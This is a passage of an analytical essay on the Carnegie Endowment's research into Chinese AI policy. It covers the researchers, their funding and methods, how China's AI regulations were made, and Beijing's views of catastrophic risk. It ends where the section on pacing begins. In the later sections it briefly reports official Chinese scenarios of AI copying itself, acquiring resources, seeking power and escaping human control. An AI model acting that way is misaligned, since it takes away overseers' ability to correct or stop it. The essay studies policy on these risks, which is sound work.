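# Carnegie Endowment research on AI policy in China: Matt Sheehan, Scott Singer and colleagues

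## The Carnegie team and how it works

The China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, studies how China develops and regulates artificial intelligence. Two of the endowment's fellows, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, direct it. Their group writes mainly about how Chinese officials arrive at rules for AI, whether China's leaders take AI's most extreme risks seriously, and how Western governments should respond to both. Most of the group's readers cannot read the Chinese sources or contact the people in Beijing who drafted them, so it matters a good deal how the team gathers its evidence.

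### The endowment and its people

The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded the Carnegie Endowment in 1910, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2022). It now has more than 200 experts and runs centers in Europe, India, the Middle East and elsewhere. Avril Haines, a former US director of national intelligence, became its eleventh president in September 2026.

The endowment takes no institutional positions on policy, and its publications carry a notice saying so. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper on Chinese robotics, states in its opening pages that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of Carnegie, its staff or its trustees. Recommendations from Sheehan or Singer are therefore theirs alone, and their colleagues are free to publish opposing ones.

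The initiative spans two of the endowment's programs. Sheehan works in the Asia Program, which covers security, governance and technology across the region. Singer works in Technology and International Affairs, which studies the large-scale risks of new technologies worldwide. In 2025 their biographies still called the project the "U.S.-China AI Initiative". The Carnegie Endowment's project page, *China AI Initiative*, lists three aims: to analyze China's AI sector, to bring Americans, Chinese and others together for talks, and to enlarge the community of analysts who study the subject.

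Sheehan came to AI from journalism. He lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the first China correspondent of the World Post, an international news site, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Matt Sheehan*. The reporting he still lists among his favorite work on his personal site, *About Matt*, has little to do with technology. One piece follows migrant workers home for the Lunar New Year, and another is about a villager who confessed to murder under torture and spent five years in prison before a court overturned the conviction. Sheehan then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute, and in 2019 published *The Transpacific Experiment*, a book on the ties between China and California. He kept his reporter's habits as a researcher, and his best-known regulatory study traces China's rules back to face-swapping apps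 and investigative news stories.

Singer took his doctorate in international relations at Oxford, studied Mandarin in Taipei and co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group. According to his Carnegie Endowment profile, *Scott Singer*, he was also a writer on the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and lead writer of a report on advanced AI for the governor of California. He works from London.

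They work with a small staff whose members cover fairly distinct subjects. Nick Corvino studies China, AI and biosecurity. Lucy Luo works on China's AI sector and international governance, while Zilan Qian, who also holds a post at the research organization GovAI, covers regulation and the effects of AI on Chinese society. Leia Wang follows industrial policy and technological competition with the United States. Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi is a senior research analyst and the lead author of the robotics paper, and Sophie Zhuang is a research assistant in the Asia Program. The project page also lists Arthur Nelson, who co-directs the technology program, and Dan Baer, a former US ambassador who runs Carnegie's Europe Program.

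Some of the team's work covers subjects other than governance. The robotics paper examines Beijing's bet that dominance in AI will come from machines that act on their own in the physical world. Sheehan has analyzed "AI+", a government plan to spread AI through the whole economy, similar to the 2015 "Internet+" campaign. The Global AI Talent Tracker, a data project from his years at MacroPolo, maps where the world's top AI researchers train and later work.

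### Who pays

The clearest public record of funding for this research concerns Sheehan. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $597,717 over two years for a project on international AI governance under his direction. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) records a second grant, from April 2025, of $443,732 over two years for research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies". Good Ventures is the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. The two grants total a little over $1 million.

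Both grants fall within the funder's focus area of "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The funder therefore already believed that these risks deserve attention when it paid for work by a scholar whose questions include whether Beijing shares that view. The two organizations were also linked through Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who moved to Carnegie in 2024. In his announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he named Sheehan among the scholars there who worked on AI risk. He also wrote that he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being and that he was married to the president of a major AI company.

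The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* lists cash gifts from July 2023 to June 2024 by size and program. Google gave between $550,000 and $999,999, partly to the Technology and International Affairs program, and OpenAI gave that program between $100,000 and $249,999. Australia's defense department and Taiwan's representative office, which both have a stake in how Washington sees China, each gave the Asia Program an amount in the same range as OpenAI's gift. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, supported a US-China dialogue on AI. The list breaks gifts down only by program, so it does not show how much of any gift went to work on China, and most of the initiative's current staff and output postdate it.

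The funding policy on the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* page bars donors from approving drafts, choosing participants or influencing findings. The board can allow a donor to stay anonymous, though the endowment describes such cases as rare. Carnegie accepts government money only from liberal democracies, which excludes the Chinese government. Funders' interests could still shape which questions Carnegie studies, and the funder of the grants to Sheehan did define their general area.

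### Documents, interviews and dialogues

The team works mostly from Chinese-language texts: regulations and their drafts, party decisions, speeches, state media, trade press, and essays by academics. It also uses interviews, fieldwork in China and conversations at expert meetings. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe this mix most explicitly in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study of a new Chinese body for AI safety. They drew on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents.

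Anyone could repeat some of their work with public evidence. They inferred that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the hub of the new body partly because its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. They also noticed that its website existed only in English, which hinted at its intended audience. Other passages rely on less visible sources. Their account of the months in 2024 when rumors circulated and rival groups seemed to be bidding for the role cites websites and a slide from a speech at the United Nations, but the debates among the people involved are the kind of thing researchers learn about from interviews. They don't name any of their interviewees in the text.

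Expert meetings are the other channel. In a Track 2 dialogue, experts from two countries talk without officially representing their governments. Official talks are called Track 1. In May 2024, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI, and at about the same time a group of experts with close government ties met unofficially in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Such meetings have multiplied since. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, has counted 12 between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues himself.

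One of Singer's co-authors works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its *International AI Safety Dialogues* advises dialogue organizers to keep confidential who said what and to consider withholding attendees' names, because people speak more freely that way. It also notes that a dialogue with a secret guest list may look less credible to outsiders.

The team's latest study, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), shows what this access adds to public sources. It examines Chinese reactions to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing", a deliberate slowing of the most advanced AI development. The foreign ministry's reply, the state newspapers' editorials and the commentary in China's business and technology press are all public. But the study also reports that "in conversations",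 some influential members of China's AI policy community voiced growing concern about the risks and an interest in pacing. Editorials in the Global Times would not have revealed this, and it may be the article's most useful finding for a foreign government deciding whether to raise the subject with Beijing.

Nobody outside can test this claim, because readers do not learn who the experts are, how many of them spoke or how close they are to decision-making. It is also unclear how the subject came up, which matters when the listener is an American researcher with a known interest in AI safety. An expert who hopes for more cooperation with the West has a reason to describe Beijing as open to it. The sample is probably skewed too, since Chinese scholars who attend dialogues with Americans tend to be internationally connected. Singer and colleagues describe the camp most worried about extreme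 risks as a minority in a policy world that cares mainly about growth and competitiveness.

None of this is unique to Carnegie. Anonymity protects people who could suffer for speaking candidly with foreigners, and without it a study of Chinese politics would have to rely largely on official statements. Others can check and correct documented claims but have to trust the researchers' judgment on claims from private conversations, so it makes sense to weigh the two differently.

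### Party, ministries and advisers

China is governed by two hierarchies, the Chinese Communist Party and the state. The Party sets the direction, mainly through the Central Committee and the smaller Politburo, and the state carries it out through the State Council, the national cabinet, and its ministries. The two overlap heavily because Party members hold the senior state posts, but the distinction still helps analysts rank documents. A Central Committee decision binds everyone below it, while a provincial official's newspaper article shows at most how officials in one part of the system interpret that decision.

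Several agencies share responsibility for AI:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main internet regulator and the lead author of the country's first AI rules. It answers to the party as well as the state, and its core business is control of what circulates online.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes and oversees industry. It houses research groups that test AI models, and it guides an alliance of AI companies.
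- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers research. In 2021 an expert committee under it issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has recently taken a larger part in AI policy.

An agency that polices content will not write the same rule as one that wants factories to adopt AI, because their interests differ. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces how such bodies turn a concern into a regulation.

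Chinese academics have more influence on policy than their titles suggest to a Western reader. Singer and colleagues describe them as main channels for policy ideas, who supply technical knowledge and news of foreign practice and often advise senior leaders. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, for example, advises the State Council and chaired the committee that issued the 2021 ethical norms. University presidents are generally party officials. Researchers can thus learn a good deal about official thinking by interviewing a well-placed professor, though the professor may equally be describing a policy he is still trying to promote.

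### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and *anquan*

Two English terms recur throughout the team's work. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. "Catastrophic risk" means the risk of very large harm from AI, such as help with making a dangerous pathogen, an attack on critical infrastructure, or a system that escapes human control. Because people usually associate such harm with the most advanced systems, "frontier risk" often means nearly the same thing. Biased decisions, privacy breaches and fake images are also serious harms, but they are a separate category, and a government can regulate them strictly while ignoring catastrophic risk.

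The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so official Chinese texts can leave unclear whether they mean the safety of a system or the security of a state or a network. The appendix to the study by Singer and colleagues gives an example from a document that China's new AI safety body circulated in Paris in February 2025 in English and Chinese. One paragraph of the English version calls on governments to improve "AI safety" and to build "AI security research networks", and the Chinese version uses *anquan* in both phrases. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that same month, and the old and new names can be identical in Chinese.

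The ambiguity can mislead readers. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, requires companies to carry out *anquan* assessments. Someone who knows only the translation "safety assessment" might imagine tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. In practice the assessments dealt primarily with politically sensitive content, in keeping with the CAC's long-standing concern with "content security". Singer and his co-authors often write "safety/security" for this reason. They infer which sense an official text intends from the harms it names nearby, taking pandemics as a sign of safety and rumors or subversion as a sign of security.

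## How China writes its AI rules

Sheehan's 2023 paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, opens by criticizing two ways Western commentators treated China's rules. Some dismissed them as meaningless because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can disregard their own regulations. Others cited them for political effect. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, called them a "wake up call to the nation" when he announced his own plans to regulate AI. Sheehan grants that both positions had some basis in reality but objects that people could hold either one without reading the rules.

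He answered the dismissive view by arguing that the rules change how companies build their products, and that those products are used in other countries. He expected Chinese content controls to affect language models as far away as Indonesia. Some later evidence supports him. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that such controls can remain when a foreign developer adapts a Chinese model. Some firms tried and failed to remove pro-party bias from a model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

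### Three regulations and a registry

Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He starts with the finished text of a regulation, breaks it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and uses drafts, state media, scholarship and company reports to trace where each one came from. He limits himself to national documents that mainly target AI or algorithms, which leaves out the 2021 privacy law and local rules on self-driving cars. He focuses mostly on three regulations.

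The first, from December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which posts, products or routes an app shows each user. Its text never mentions "artificial intelligence". Its origins go back to 2017, when party newspapers attacked Toutiao, a popular news app where an algorithm picked the stories and no editor was responsible for them. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy" and manually intervene in lists of hot topics so that they reflect official values. Users may switch off personalized recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms for unreasonable price discrimination.

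Chinese regulators signed the deep synthesis regulation in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulation applies to algorithms that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. It bans fake news, requires users to register under their real names, and requires providers to watermark generated content and visibly label content that might mislead people.

The regulation technically covered chatbots too, but officials had designed it for deepfakes, and labels are less useful on text. So in April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI. It would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and to ensure that their models' output was true and accurate. Sheehan thought this might be impossible for models that learn from millions of web pages and sometimes invent facts.

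All three texts rely on the algorithm registry, a government database. Developers whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilize people must file information there, including the datasets they trained on and a self-assessment of *anquan*. The public sees only an abbreviated version of each filing. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the sequel to his first paper, Sheehan (2024) explains that the registry began as a record-keeping system. In 2023, regulators started to withhold acceptance until a generative model satisfied them, which made registration work much like a license. Under a draft standard from October 2023, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and over 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

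Sheehan found two possible origins for the registry. Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, proposed one in 2016 after the death of a student who had received bogus medical treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use, though the Chinese registry covers private companies. Sheehan concludes that the rules give citizens meaningful protection against companies but not against the party-state.

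### Common features and motives

Sheehan identifies three structural features that the regulations share. First, they target algorithms, where other governments might regulate computing power or only the final product, and some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. Second, they give officials tools and skills that can be reused. At early meetings about the registry, company representatives had to explain their systems to CAC officials in metaphors, but the officials gained practice with each new rule. Third, the rules are narrow and often revised. The European Union's AI Act is meant to cover the whole technology, whereas Chinese regulators write a rule for one group of applications and issue another when the first proves inadequate. Companies find this confusing, but the regulators accept that.

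Sheehan ranks control of information, and the political stability that depends on it, first among the motives for China's AI rules. The second motive is to deal with AI's social, ethical and economic effects on people in China, a goal he thinks foreigners overlook. The third is to lead the world in developing AI. He considers leadership in *governing* AI only a "nice-to-have".

He has decent evidence for that last judgment. A government that wanted to lead the global debate would probably not have started with recommendation algorithms, which barely featured in it, or with "deep synthesis", a term nobody used outside China. Chinese policy advisers even described going first as a handicap, because they had hoped to learn from the EU's law, which was taking too long. *Don't Assume China's AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, conjectures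 that Beijing may have wanted to show foreigners how quickly it could act. China has since pursued leadership more openly. In November 2026 its legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but that is weak evidence of why officials wrote domestic rules on news feeds five years earlier.

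### The policy funnel

Sheehan's model of how an issue becomes a regulation has four layers:

1. Real-world roots: a new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what officials can do about it.
2. Xi Jinping and party ideology: the leadership's worldview determines what counts as a problem and how officials understand it.
3. The "world of ideas": scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions.
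4. The party and state bureaucracies: agencies draft the rule, bargain over it and issue it.

Most of the work on the AI rules took place in the third and fourth layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed these regulations in detail, though many foreign observers assume he decides everything important. State media did not credit him with directing them, although they often do so in other fields, and the texts lacked the uncompromising quality of policies he is known to control, such as the "zero COVID" lockdowns.

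The 2024 paper describes the bureaucratic stage in more detail. One bureau of the CAC leads the drafting and may consult over a hundred outside experts, some of whom write passages themselves. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then to the public for comment. The ministries then see a revised version, and some of them sign the final text. Co-signatories can add their own concerns. For example, the final rule on recommendation algorithms, which the antitrust regulator signed, contained a new clause against using algorithms for monopolistic practices.

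The funnel is a loose theory. Issues can "pinball" between layers, as Sheehan puts it, and the layers' order and weight vary, so it is hard to imagine a regulation that would not fit. The funnel is more useful as a guide to where early signs of a rule may appear, such as a campaign in party newspapers or a new technical committee.

### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

The deep synthesis regulation shows the whole process. In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip went viral, and within two days he removed it and apologized. Two months later a subcommittee of the legislature announced an amendment to the civil code that banned faking a person's likeness by technical means. In August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store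 within days of its release. The CAC responded in November with a hurried regulation that required labels on fake audio and video.

The CAC was also preparing more thorough rules. In early 2019 it had asked an alliance of AI companies and research bodies to set up a committee on AI's role in online content. The committee collected examples of deepfake software and worked on ways to test detection tools. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included deepfakes in a long list of legal problems to address by 2025, which amounted to a mandate for the CAC.

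By then Tencent, the company behind the WeChat app and a large games and video business, was trying to steer the discussion. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific name for AI-generated content as a whole and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The think tank described uses in entertainment, education and health care. It acknowledged risks such as fraud and election interference, but advised governments not to rush into regulation. State media had never used the term before then. In January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of its draft regulation.

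The final regulation may have been broader than Tencent wanted. "Deepfakes" had mostly meant face swaps, but "deep synthesis" also included generated text and image enhancement, and the regulation covered all of these. Sheehan can document when these events happened, but he calls it a mystery how the term reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from the general debate. Officials may also have planned a broad rule from the start.

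Sheehan's evidence is stronger for a clause on delivery workers in the recommendation regulation. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of the two dominant food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, whose algorithms set such tight deadlines that drivers ran red lights to meet them. The article, which drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, caused an outcry. Less than a year later, the CAC's draft regulation included protections for workers whose pay and schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the article had prompted them. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan states in its registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But drivers' working conditions may not have improved much, and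 police continued to detain people who organized strikes.

### The swing between control and growth

Regulators signed the final version of the generative AI rules on July 10, 2023, the day Sheehan's first paper came out. The paper now includes a note that the final rules are "significantly less restrictive" than the draft. Sheehan had described the pressure for change, with scholars and companies openly debating how to keep content controls without stifling a young industry. He had not predicted how much the CAC would relax the rules.

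Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) lists the concessions in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The final rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they exempt research and many business uses. The draft required providers to ensure that their output was accurate, but the final rules require only that they take appropriate measures to make it so. Regulators also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content.

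In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Singer and Sheehan explain this retreat as part of a cycle in which China's leaders loosen controls and use technology to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | Technological confidence | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
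| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | High | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | First two AI regulations, penalties for tech giants |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer generative AI rules |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

The authors write that confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. Their description of the first era doesn't quite support this, since the economy was growing well while officials still saw China as behind in AI. Policy was loose in that period, so perceived technological standing may matter more than the economy. The boundaries between eras are also blurry. In April 2018, during the supposedly permissive years, the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

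If confidence does matter most, DeepSeek's success should have brought tighter control, and Singer and Sheehan found some signs of it. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly surrendered their passports, and the government planned digital identity documents that would give it more user data and companies less. Yet they also offer a reason for continued leniency that is unrelated to cycles. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a politically awkward reply threatens the party less than a viral post does.

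### The national AI law and the rules that came instead

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft of a comprehensive AI law for the legislature. Sheehan expected the law to build on the narrow regulations, much as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had followed years of piecemeal internet rules. He wrote that there was no firm deadline, but that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, with another six to eighteen months for revision.

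China has no such law. In February 2024 Sheehan wrote that China was debating whether to have one at all, and the 2025 paper reported that Beijing had put it off in favor of gradual changes to existing rules. In its agenda for 2025, the State Council promised only to advance "legislative efforts" on AI, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

Official interest revived in 2026. In its plan for the year, issued in May, the State Council said it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", the National Law Review reported. In November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) repeated the promise. Caixin's report on those remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

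Chinese scholars now defend the slow approach as a deliberate choice. Zhang Linghan, whom Sheehan named in 2023 as a scholar to watch, describes a pattern of rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two other legal scholars recommended sector-specific rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They also wanted to eventually move the registry's requirements into higher-level legislation. Sheehan had described a similar sequence on a much shorter timetable.

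In the meantime, regulators have kept adding to existing rules. Measures adopted in March 2025 require both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, extending the labeling duties of the deep synthesis regulation. In October 2025 lawmakers added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that a draft revision of the road traffic law, submitted to lawmakers in August 2026, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Regulators have also turned to companion chatbots. The legal publisher Chambers describes an initiative aimed at services that imitate human thinking and communication and interact emotionally with the public. These changes fit the habit Sheehan described of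 writing narrow rules and revising them often, though he was wrong about how soon a general law would follow.

He was half right about the agencies. In 2023 he doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content, and he expected the science and industry ministries to gain influence. Instead, the NDRC gained influence, though he had not listed it among the main players. It signed the final generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and signing order reflects rank in the Chinese system. Its officials now speak publicly for the AI law. The CAC still controls content and the registry, where generative AI filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

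### Zhang's rival account

Angela Huyue Zhang, who was a law professor at the University of Hong Kong when she wrote her article, accepts much of this history and cites Sheehan's work. She agrees that fear of losing control over public discourse drove AI regulation. But she thinks most commentary overstates how restrictive the rules are, and she reads the generative AI measures mainly as a message to investors and officials.

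Zhang draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams's idea of law's "expressive power". A law can change behavior by conveying information and by giving people a common point to coordinate around, even if nobody enforces it strictly. Zhang thinks this matters especially in China, where agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to the leadership for cues. The final generative AI rules largely restate existing law. They forbid infringement of intellectual property in training data, for example, without defining what counts as infringement. Businesses could learn from the rules that the advocates of growth had prevailed over the CAC, and this message was credible because several ministries had fought over the text. The government also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them harshly.

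Zhang and Sheehan disagree partly about the motives behind the rules. Sheehan ranks AI's effects on ordinary people above industrial growth, whereas Zhang finds that the recent measures offer the public little protection. Both rely on cases that suit their arguments. Sheehan's best evidence, the delivery workers' clause, dates from 2021, when the economy was strong and the party was disciplining technology companies. Zhang's main example dates from 2023, when the government badly needed investment. The 2025 paper narrows the disagreement by treating the relative weight of control and growth as dependent on circumstances.

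Sheehan and Zhang also disagree about the rules' effects. Sheehan thinks even an imperfect rule builds capacity, because officials learn about the technology and gain tools, such as the registry, that they can use later. Zhang concedes that content controls are strict, but expects leniency elsewhere to leave regulators behind the technology. She thinks Beijing would respond decisively to a clear danger from AI, but its leaders might not recognize one until the harm was irreversible.

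## Do Chinese leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Zhang fears that Beijing might recognize a danger too late. China's AI regulations mostly police content, so they reveal little about what the country's leaders think of AI-designed pathogens or systems that escape human control. In four studies from August 2024 to November 2026, the Carnegie team has looked for evidence elsewhere. Its conclusions have changed only in detail over that time. Some of China's most eminent scientists are worried and their language has entered party and government documents, but the leadership still puts economic growth first. It is harder to judge whether this language changes what officials and companies do.

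### From scientists to party documents

In 2021 the computer scientist Gao Wen co-wrote a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Such a system might improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human abilities. Gao and his co-authors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) treats the paper as an early sign of concern. Foreign researchers had long made the same argument, but Gao sat on high-level advisory bodies and was then the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

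More scientists spoke up after ChatGPT appeared. The most prominent was Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In October 2023 he, Xue Lan and Western AI pioneers published a paper in which they asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next summer, as Singer and colleagues record, Yao said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". At the same conference, Gao called AGI a distant possibility.

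Official texts began to include similar ideas. In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that echoed the call for human control in the 2021 ethical norms. Sheehan takes this as a sign that the top leadership had endorsed the principle. He gives less weight to China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier risks from a British summit that November. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had reason to sign it anyway because they feared being excluded from international governance.

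Sheehan's main evidence is a clause in the decision issued in July 2024 by the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. The clause called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan suggests a more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The drafters did not define *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", so he inferred its meaning from the clause's position. The clause is in the part of the decision on national security, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. It comes immediately after a call for stronger cybersecurity. The decision deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the clause is not about censorship and that the party was treating AI as a possible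 source of large-scale harm to the public.

The placement does make it unlikely that the drafters meant censorship. It is weaker evidence that they meant runaway AI, because a call to protect AI systems from hackers would fit equally well beside cybersecurity. Official commentary didn't settle which risks they meant. An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and "norms of international relations". A later op-ed in the People's Daily did call for research into "frontier safety technology", but Singer and colleagues note that its author was an official in Jiangsu Province. Sheehan acknowledged that he could not tell which risks the party had in mind or what it would do about them.

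### A safety institute that faces abroad

He said a Chinese body similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, with a core mission of advancing the testing of frontier systems, would be an especially strong signal of official concern. In February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched alongside an AI summit in Paris, and its backers described it as China's version of such an institute.

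This only partly met Sheehan's test. From interviews and a survey of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main role was to represent China in international discussions, though it also advised the government. It did not test models. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations, some of which run tests, including a few on whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear.

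The study is most informative about the people behind the network, whom it calls policy entrepreneurs. These are well-connected experts who promote an idea until the state adopts it. They included Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the network in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned the UN Security Council about extinction risks from AI. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes in late 2023, these experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Forming a network spared the government from choosing among the groups that seemed to be bidding for the role.

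Singer and his co-authors believe these experts are sincere, but they think the state supported CnAISDA because it was "a passport to important conversations" that Beijing wanted to join. CnAISDA's lack of domestic duties fits that explanation, as does its name, which puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. They could not establish exactly how CnAISDA related to the government, or which agency had supported it.

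They found better evidence of high-level concern in a Politburo study session of April 2025, only the second on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The researchers thought regulation might follow. A standards body later issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*.

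Singer and colleagues also set the World AI Conference in July 2025 as a test of CnAISDA's influence on policy inside China. They would look at how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed. At the conference, China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan that promised to guide the technology's safe development worldwide, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The plan shows that Beijing wanted to be seen leading on AI safety, but an international plan is only weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence at home. Sheehan and Singer did not return to the test in their article on Chinese views of AI risk that October.

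### The AI Safety Governance Framework

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines a more detailed document, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response center, released it in September 2025. Experts from government-linked institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it.

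Version 1.0 had come out within weeks of Sheehan's 2024 article and gave his thesis some early support. Its drafters said they could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0 they added that AI might first make a sudden "leap" in intelligence. The new version covers nearly thirty risks, among them a steep fall in demand for traditional labor. Three of its entries bear directly on catastrophic risk:

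| Risk | Concern in version 2.0 | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons | Exclude sensitive material from training data |
| Loss of control | Humans could lose the final say over AI systems | Human control at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations |
| Open-source models | Flaws could spread to models built on them, and criminals could train malicious versions | Assess more closely how flaws spread |

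The countermeasures are less developed than the concerns. Sheehan and Singer call the countermeasure for open-source models "unsatisfying". An off switch is also of limited use against an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere, which is part of the framework's own scenario.

None of this is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of version 1.0, and ten days after version 2.0 came out, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But Sheehan and Singer's examples of finished standards all concern labels for AI-generated content, which the CAC had been regulating for years. These examples show that a framework can lead to real obligations in an area the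 regulator already cared about, but not that the same will happen with weapons or loss of control. Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain the priority.

Official language has since grown stronger. Version 3.0 appeared in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that it contains a warning about a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, an idea close to the one in Gao's 2021 paper. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That phrase need not refer to a catastrophe, since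 it could also cover an agent that deletes the wrong files.

### Chinese reactions to pacing

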